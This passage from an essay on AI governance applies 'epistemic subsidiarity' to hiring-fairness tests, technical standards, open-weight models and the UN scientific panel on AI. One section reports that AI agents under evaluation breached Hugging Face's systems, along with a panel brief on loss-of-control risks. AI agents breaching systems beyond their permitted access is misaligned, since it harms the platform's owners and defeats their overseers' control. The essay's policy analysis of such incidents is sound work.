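Deciding whether the system is unfair to group B is harder. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule would flag the selection ratio of 0.76. But an auditor who compared rejections instead (50 in group A and 62 in group B) would get a ratio of 0.81, which a four-fifths threshold would not flag.

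A standard test for comparing two proportions would also not flag the system at the usual 5% significance level, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

An auditor could also look only at qualified applicants. Suppose 60 people in group A and 48 in group B are qualified, and the system selects 45 and 36 of them. It then selects 75% of the qualified applicants in each group, and the gap disappears. But somebody has to define "qualified", and a definition that relies on past managers' ratings may carry over their prejudices.

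| Layer | What a global standard can fix | What the principle would leave to national procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Definitions of the selection rate, ratio and gap | Nothing |
| Choice of measure | Formulas for each measure and its known weaknesses | Which measure matters in hiring |
| Pass mark | How to report the uncertainty in a result | Whether 0.76 is acceptable, and what could justify it |
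| Evidence | How to document a test so that others can repeat it | How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it |
| Authority | A duty to record who decided and why | Whether a court, a regulator or a representative body decides |

Jasanoff's view of expertise supports this division. In her interview with Harvard Magazine, she accepts that a tightly knit scientific community may settle a specialized question, such as whether a subatomic particle has been discovered. When the answer matters to wider society, she expects people to want more lay involvement, longer deliberation and more transparency.

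Epistemic subsidiarity protects the way each country arrives at a standard, even if the resulting standards are the same. In the United States, a rejected applicant can sue, and each side can bring its own statistician. In Germany, elected works councils have a legal say over a company's selection guidelines, including those drawn up with AI. Both countries might settle on a pass mark of 0.8 without any conflict with the principle. A problem would arise if an international committee wrote 0.8 into a certification test and neither the courts nor the works councils could reopen the question.

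A standard can also leave these choices to companies rather than countries. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets no pass mark, so each company chooses its own. Epistemic subsidiarity protects public reasoning, which does not include a company's internal policy. A flexible global standard therefore satisfies the principle only if a national institution takes up the questions the standard leaves open.

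### Values in the technical text

The EU has long used harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label that lets a product be sold across its market, for goods such as toys and machinery. But nobody had used them to attest to compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act, as Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Engineers can reasonably agree on how hot a kettle's handle may get, but they have no similar expertise in how far two ethnic groups' chances of getting a job may differ. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, also finds that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

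The committee that drafts a standard influences whose expertise counts and which harms a company has to look for. Committee work takes time and money, and large companies can spare more of both than unions or charities. These companies' priorities can therefore enter a standard as if they were purely technical requirements.

The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* says the European standard-setting system works well for making products compatible and for securing minimum levels of health and safety. But it proposes a second track for standards that support digital legislation, in which the Commission would preside over the drafting.

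This would probably make the drafting more accountable, but it would move control to Brussels rather than to national procedures. Hennessy and Mügge show that the Commission already has hard and soft ways to influence how standards bodies operate and what they produce. A country that objects to a common fairness test may not care much whether industry or the Commission had more influence over writing it. The critics make a good case that standards committees are the wrong place to settle questions about rights, but they don't establish that national regulators, which industry can also capture, would do better.

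### The case for common standards

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend voluntary standards that private bodies develop through open processes with many kinds of participants. They call this a "second-best" approach for when ideal governance is out of reach, and one advantage they cite is that it can scale globally. Their argument can fit with epistemic subsidiarity, because a truly voluntary standard overrides no one. The conflict starts when trade law or the AI Act attaches legal consequences to the standard.

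Common standards also reduce duplication. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes a patchwork of overlapping demands from standards bodies, industry consortia and governments. A company that sells the hiring system in 20 countries might have to run 20 test protocols to produce the same ratio of 0.76. The extra tests would burden small companies most and would not benefit applicants.

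Chemical regulation has a partial solution. Since 1981, members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data when laboratories follow agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Each government still decides how to interpret the data and whether to allow the chemical. AI developers could similarly test a system once and submit the results to every government. But this would work less well for hiring systems than for chemicals, because how a system treats Danish applicants is little evidence of how it will treat Indian ones.

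Small states have a particular interest in shared tests, because many countries could not test an advanced model by themselves. A country whose regulator has no engineers gains little from a right to reason in its own way. Estonia's standards body, EVS, has adopted the European quality management standard as EVS-EN 18286, which gives Estonian companies a practical framework that the country did not have to write alone. But a state that can't afford testers probably can't afford to send many experts to drafting committees either. Regional testing centres would help, as would a right to question foreign testers about their assumptions, provided that each country kept the final decision about use on its territory.

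Another proposal is to divide the work among standards bodies. ISO and IEC have strong reputations and broad membership, but they work slowly and have trouble with value-laden questions. They could concentrate on issues that specialists already understand well, while newer organisations working with regulators develop tests for the most advanced systems. This would help with speed but wouldn't settle questions of value. The four-fifths rule is almost 50 years old and simple to calculate, yet countries can still disagree about whether to use it. Technical maturity is therefore a poor guide to which questions a global body should decide.

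### Models that anyone can copy

A biased hiring system mostly harms people in the country where employers use it. A model with dangerous capabilities is a harder case if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone with enough computing power can then run it. Copies cross borders almost instantly, users can remove safeguards through further training, and the developer can't recall them. If one country clears such a model after lax testing, it exposes every other country to the risk. Different national standards can coexist only if the risks each country accepts can be contained, and published weights are even harder to contain than pollen from genetically modified crops.

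Suppose ten countries test a dangerous model separately, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent and one clearance is enough for release, the chance of release is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Regulatory arbitrage makes this worse, since a developer can go straight to the country with the weakest tests. The EU can make foreign companies comply with its rules before they sell in Europe, but this does little to stop Europeans from downloading a model file published elsewhere.

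Differences between regulators are often useful, because one may notice what another missed, whereas a flaw in a uniform test would affect every country at once. But this benefit depends on a regulator's refusal to approve a model having some effect, and once the model's weights are public, even the most careful regulator's refusal protects almost nobody.

Epistemic subsidiarity can accommodate this case, since serious harm to other countries is surely a good ground for harmonisation. One compromise is a common set of minimum tests, with each country judging for itself whether the results are adequate. This is reasonable for hiring systems but not enough for published weights, because a country could still approve a release after an alarming result. The common rule would also have to limit which releases a country can approve, for example by prohibiting the release of weights for any model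 that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

Such a limit would take away part of what the principle protects, but countries could still be stricter and could judge less dangerous models in their own ways. They would also need a say in setting the limit, because test results depend on how hard the testers push a model and which tools they give it, and people can reasonably disagree about how much help counts as "substantial".

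The limit would also bind only the countries that accept it. ISO and IEC can't stop a government from ignoring a test result, so cross-border harm is a better argument for a treaty or coordinated national laws than for a technical standard alone. The argument also covers only a particular kind of model, and doesn't justify a global rule on whether 0.76 is fair.

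## Applying the principle to an international scientific panel on AI

An international scientific panel has less formal power than a treaty or a standards committee. It reviews existing research for many governments and publishes a summary that they are free to ignore. But its members choose which questions to ask, how to define the subject and which studies are good enough to count. A government that dislikes a technical standard can point to the clause it would change, but it can easily overlook a question that the panel's members never asked.

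### How the climate and biodiversity panels reason

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published work in cycles of six to seven years and does no original research. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). IPBES, a biodiversity panel founded in 2012, has a similar arrangement, and its assessments take about three years.

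*Knowing like a global expert organization* (Borie and colleagues) compares how the two panels produce knowledge, drawing on about 600 documents, 43 interviews about the IPCC and 46 about IPBES. It describes the IPCC's output as a "view from nowhere", Jasanoff's phrase for American regulatory science. Researchers first use mathematical models to calculate how the climate will change, and only afterwards ask how this will affect societies. The leading measure is the average temperature at the Earth's surface, which is also central to negotiations between governments. Critics object that this approach makes climate look like the main cause of people's fortunes, when a farmer's losses in a drought also depend on things like irrigation and debt.

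IPBES aimed for a "view from everywhere". Its members adopted a diagram that places "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from nature, alongside the more holistic idea of "Mother Earth". Supporters compared the diagram to the Rosetta Stone because they hoped it would let scientists and holders of indigenous and local knowledge work together.

Borie and colleagues conclude that the IPCC and IPBES both offer "views from somewhere", shaped by the priorities of certain powerful actors. They propose the term "institutional epistemology" for an expert body's settled ways of producing and combining knowledge, which extends civic epistemology from countries to organisations. If they are right, a global panel can't simply collect what each country knows, because it has its own way of reasoning. Their evidence is uneven, though. Most of the interviews took place between 2011 and 2014, and the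 IPCC refused the kind of independent observation that IPBES allowed.

The IPCC's preferred measure also has a physical justification, because greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere and a global average therefore measures something real. Biodiversity has no established equivalent. AI is a mixed case, because a published model is the same file in Nairobi and Berlin, but its effects on a hospital or labour market depend on existing local conditions.

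In their conference abstract for *The Politics of Global Environmental Expertise*, Esguerra and Beck argue that the IPCC and IPBES are powerful players despite claiming to be neutral. They invoke Jasanoff's principle by name, calling for "novel forms of epistemic subsidiarity" in the two bodies' future role, but the abstract does not describe these forms.

### One bar for unequal evidence

Every panel has to decide how much evidence it needs before it reports a finding. Elabbar's *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice* argues that requiring the same high standard of evidence for every region can be unjust. A strict panel makes fewer mistakes but also reaches fewer conclusions. In a 2019 report, for instance, IPCC authors entered "no assessment" in some tables where they had fewer than three papers. Most of these gaps are in poorly studied regions. One review of heatwave research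 found 854 study sites, of which 584 were in North America, one in South America and none in Africa.

The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine that a panel looks at 20 possible effects of AI in each of two countries and reports an effect only if at least three studies support it. It reports 15 effects for the first country but only two for the second, where another ten have a single study each. AI might still affect both countries equally. Accepting single studies would raise the second country's total to 12, but if one in five of those studies is wrong, about two of the ten added findings would be false.

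Science can't settle whether ten more findings are worth two errors. Elabbar argues that justice favours the lower bar when basic interests such as life and health are at stake and the extra findings would help the people concerned. Vulnerable countries often need evidence of local harm to obtain climate finance, and a Liberian delegate told the UN's Green Climate Fund that "people die because they don’t have the data". Elabbar accepts that a lower bar can backfire, for example if a poor country spends scarce money on a measure that doesn't work.

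The philosopher Stephen John, whose work Elabbar discusses, defends a fixed, high standard of evidence. Governments with opposing interests can all accept findings that meet it, and they can reuse those findings without checking how strict the standard was. If the standard varied, a count of 12 findings in one country would not be comparable to a count of 15 in another.

A further worry is that errors could damage trust in a scientific panel. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF. India's government disputed the claim in 2009, and the IPCC withdrew it early the next year. India could draw on its own glaciologists, which many countries cannot do. The WWF report is the kind of source, outside peer-reviewed research, that Elabbar wants the IPCC to use more for poorly studied regions. Elabbar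 replies that trust in the IPCC now depends on fairness and inclusion as well as on avoiding errors. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that another such error would do little damage.

A panel could keep the high standard of evidence for its main findings and publish weaker evidence separately, stating how many studies support each claim and of what kind. Each government could then decide how much evidence is enough. This would fit epistemic subsidiarity better than Elabbar's own proposal, under which the panel still sets the standard for each region. Some readers would ignore the information about the studies, but if the panel leaves weaker evidence out, readers can also mistake its absence for evidence that there is no harm.

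### How the UN set up its AI panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs, and its remit excludes military AI. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

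The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, reports that the US representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This argument differs from epistemic subsidiarity, because a non-prescriptive report leaves American agencies free to assess AI by their own methods. Britain came closer to the principle when it urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of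 opinion, and to publish the procedure.

The International AI Safety Report is an older project that focuses on the risks of advanced AI. Its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report* (2024), had 75 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The table compares the four bodies.

| Body | Role of governments | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Help set questions, review drafts and approve the summary | Six to seven years |
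| IPBES | Help set questions, review drafts and approve the summary | About three years |
| UN AI panel | Nominate candidates and appoint members, but do not approve the text | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers, but do not control the text | Roughly yearly |

### Local evidence and disagreement in the first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, after about three months of work. The panel acknowledges that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-language settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs. It warns that policy built on this research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

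Its best example is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. An English-language test of the same system would not have revealed these errors, so a health ministry that relied on that test could approve a dangerous product.

The panel is less careful with an example about jobs. Employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that institutions change AI's effects. They may well, but the Danish result is not limited to young workers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions.

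Benchmarks, the standardised tests that researchers give to AI models, could become for AI what average temperature is for the climate. The report's evidence opens with rising benchmark scores, and a later chart shows an index that combines about 40 benchmarks into one number. Such scores are useful for tracking general progress but are little help in deciding whether a hospital in Asmara should use a model. The panel itself holds that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its users and setting.

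The panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement. The report does this for economics, where forecasts run from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. But it doesn't identify the points on which the panel's own members disagree, noting only that they declare "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point. Signed dissents would be more useful to governments because they can show exactly which assumption divides the experts, as a dissenting opinion did in the EU's dispute over the Amflora potato.

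### What the report leaves to governments

The UN panel describes national regulation as fragmented and warns of "fundamentally contradictory rules". It also calls for "shared evidence standards", which could mean a common way of documenting tests or a common threshold for how much evidence is enough, and its report doesn't distinguish the two. Epistemic subsidiarity supports common documentation but gives governments a reason to resist a common threshold.

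The panel comes close to prescribing policy when it writes that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare. The report also describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice than those without AI, but underperformed on a later test. Those with an AI tutor designed to give hints did 127% better in practice, and the design reduced the later harm. From the same trial, one government could reasonably conclude that schools should buy better AI tutors, and another that children should wait until someone has shown lasting benefits.

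The report's definition of AI also involves choices, such as describing AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and presenting training data as a form of experience. Lawmakers who adopted this language might treat a hiring system as an independent actor and focus less on the company that designed it. The report partly answers this worry by also emphasising developers' design decisions and legal accountability. Its focus on general-purpose models may matter more in practice, because many systems that affect people's jobs or benefits are built for narrow tasks.

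### Independence and the Hugging Face brief

The Council on Foreign Relations article questions whether the panel can be independent of industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Excluding them would deprive the panel of inside knowledge, and its report already treats outsiders' far poorer knowledge of developers' systems as a problem. Disclosing members' industry ties is a reasonable compromise and fits American practice, but a German audience might still ask who on the panel represents workers.

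The panel is also not fully independent of the UN. According to the article, member states did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, yet that office coordinates it. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The panel's acknowledged donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

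The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with an incident in summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), reports the brief's main finding that halting the incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. The brief separates what happened from what could happen later and does not predict a severe loss of control.

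A global panel makes most sense for subjects like this one, because how the agents behaved does not depend on national perspective. The brief also raises the possibility that AI safety is now partly a matter of collective security, and not only of how companies run themselves. That goes beyond the technical evidence, since a country could accept every finding about the agents and still prefer to handle such failures through liability law. The panel published the brief as an advance unedited version on 21 September, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

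### Countries with little research of their own

UN Secretary-General António Guterres defends the panel by saying it lets all states take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, Newsday reports. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, call the panel's report a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

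The argument for shared evidence is a good one, and it is consistent with epistemic subsidiarity, because a parliament whose only information comes from the companies selling the models has little to reason with. But a country that depends on the panel for evidence will probably also adopt its definitions and priorities, because it has nothing to compare them with. If the panel asks the wrong questions, the countries that benefit most from shared evidence therefore stand to be harmed most.

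### Changing the panel without just adding seats

The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review in its 2027–28 session, so the panel's design could still change. One option is greater government involvement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developing countries wanted a limited channel for guidance and more say over nominations during the negotiations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The article also reports that the IPCC's approval procedures have become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

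Letting governments choose the panel's questions would serve the principle better than letting them approve the wording of its reports. A ministry in Ethiopia could ask how medical translation performs in Tigrinya without gaining any power over the answer. The panel has already offered to take on new tasks from member states. More government nominations alone would mostly add seats, because an official nominee doesn't bring a country's courts, regulators and public debates to the panel.

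Separate reports on advanced risks would also make sense. Dangerous capabilities cross borders and need frequent technical assessment, while effects on schools or hiring need slower work with local evidence. The International AI Safety Report already does much to separate the two. But Bengio both led its 2026 edition and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's report cites that edition for its central "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must act before the evidence is clear. The two reports are therefore not fully independent. A separate report meets the principle only if it is limited to what the systems can do and how likely the harms are, and leaves each country to decide which risks to accept.

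Knowledge gained from experience is harder to include well. A nurse who catches a dangerous mistranslation, or a works council that has watched a hiring system in use, knows something that a benchmark may miss. The panel would meet the principle if such people's reports could add a question to its agenda or lead it to withdraw a general claim that a system works. Inviting them only to comment on a finished draft would add participants without giving them that influence.

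Countries could also publish their own responses to each annual report, using whatever procedure their citizens already accept. Germany might convene a representative commission and the United States might hold adversarial hearings, while smaller countries could work through regional bodies. The panel would then have to answer the objections in its next report, which is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. This would cost more than adding members and would slow the panel down, but it would help governments see whether they disagree about the evidence or only about what to do.
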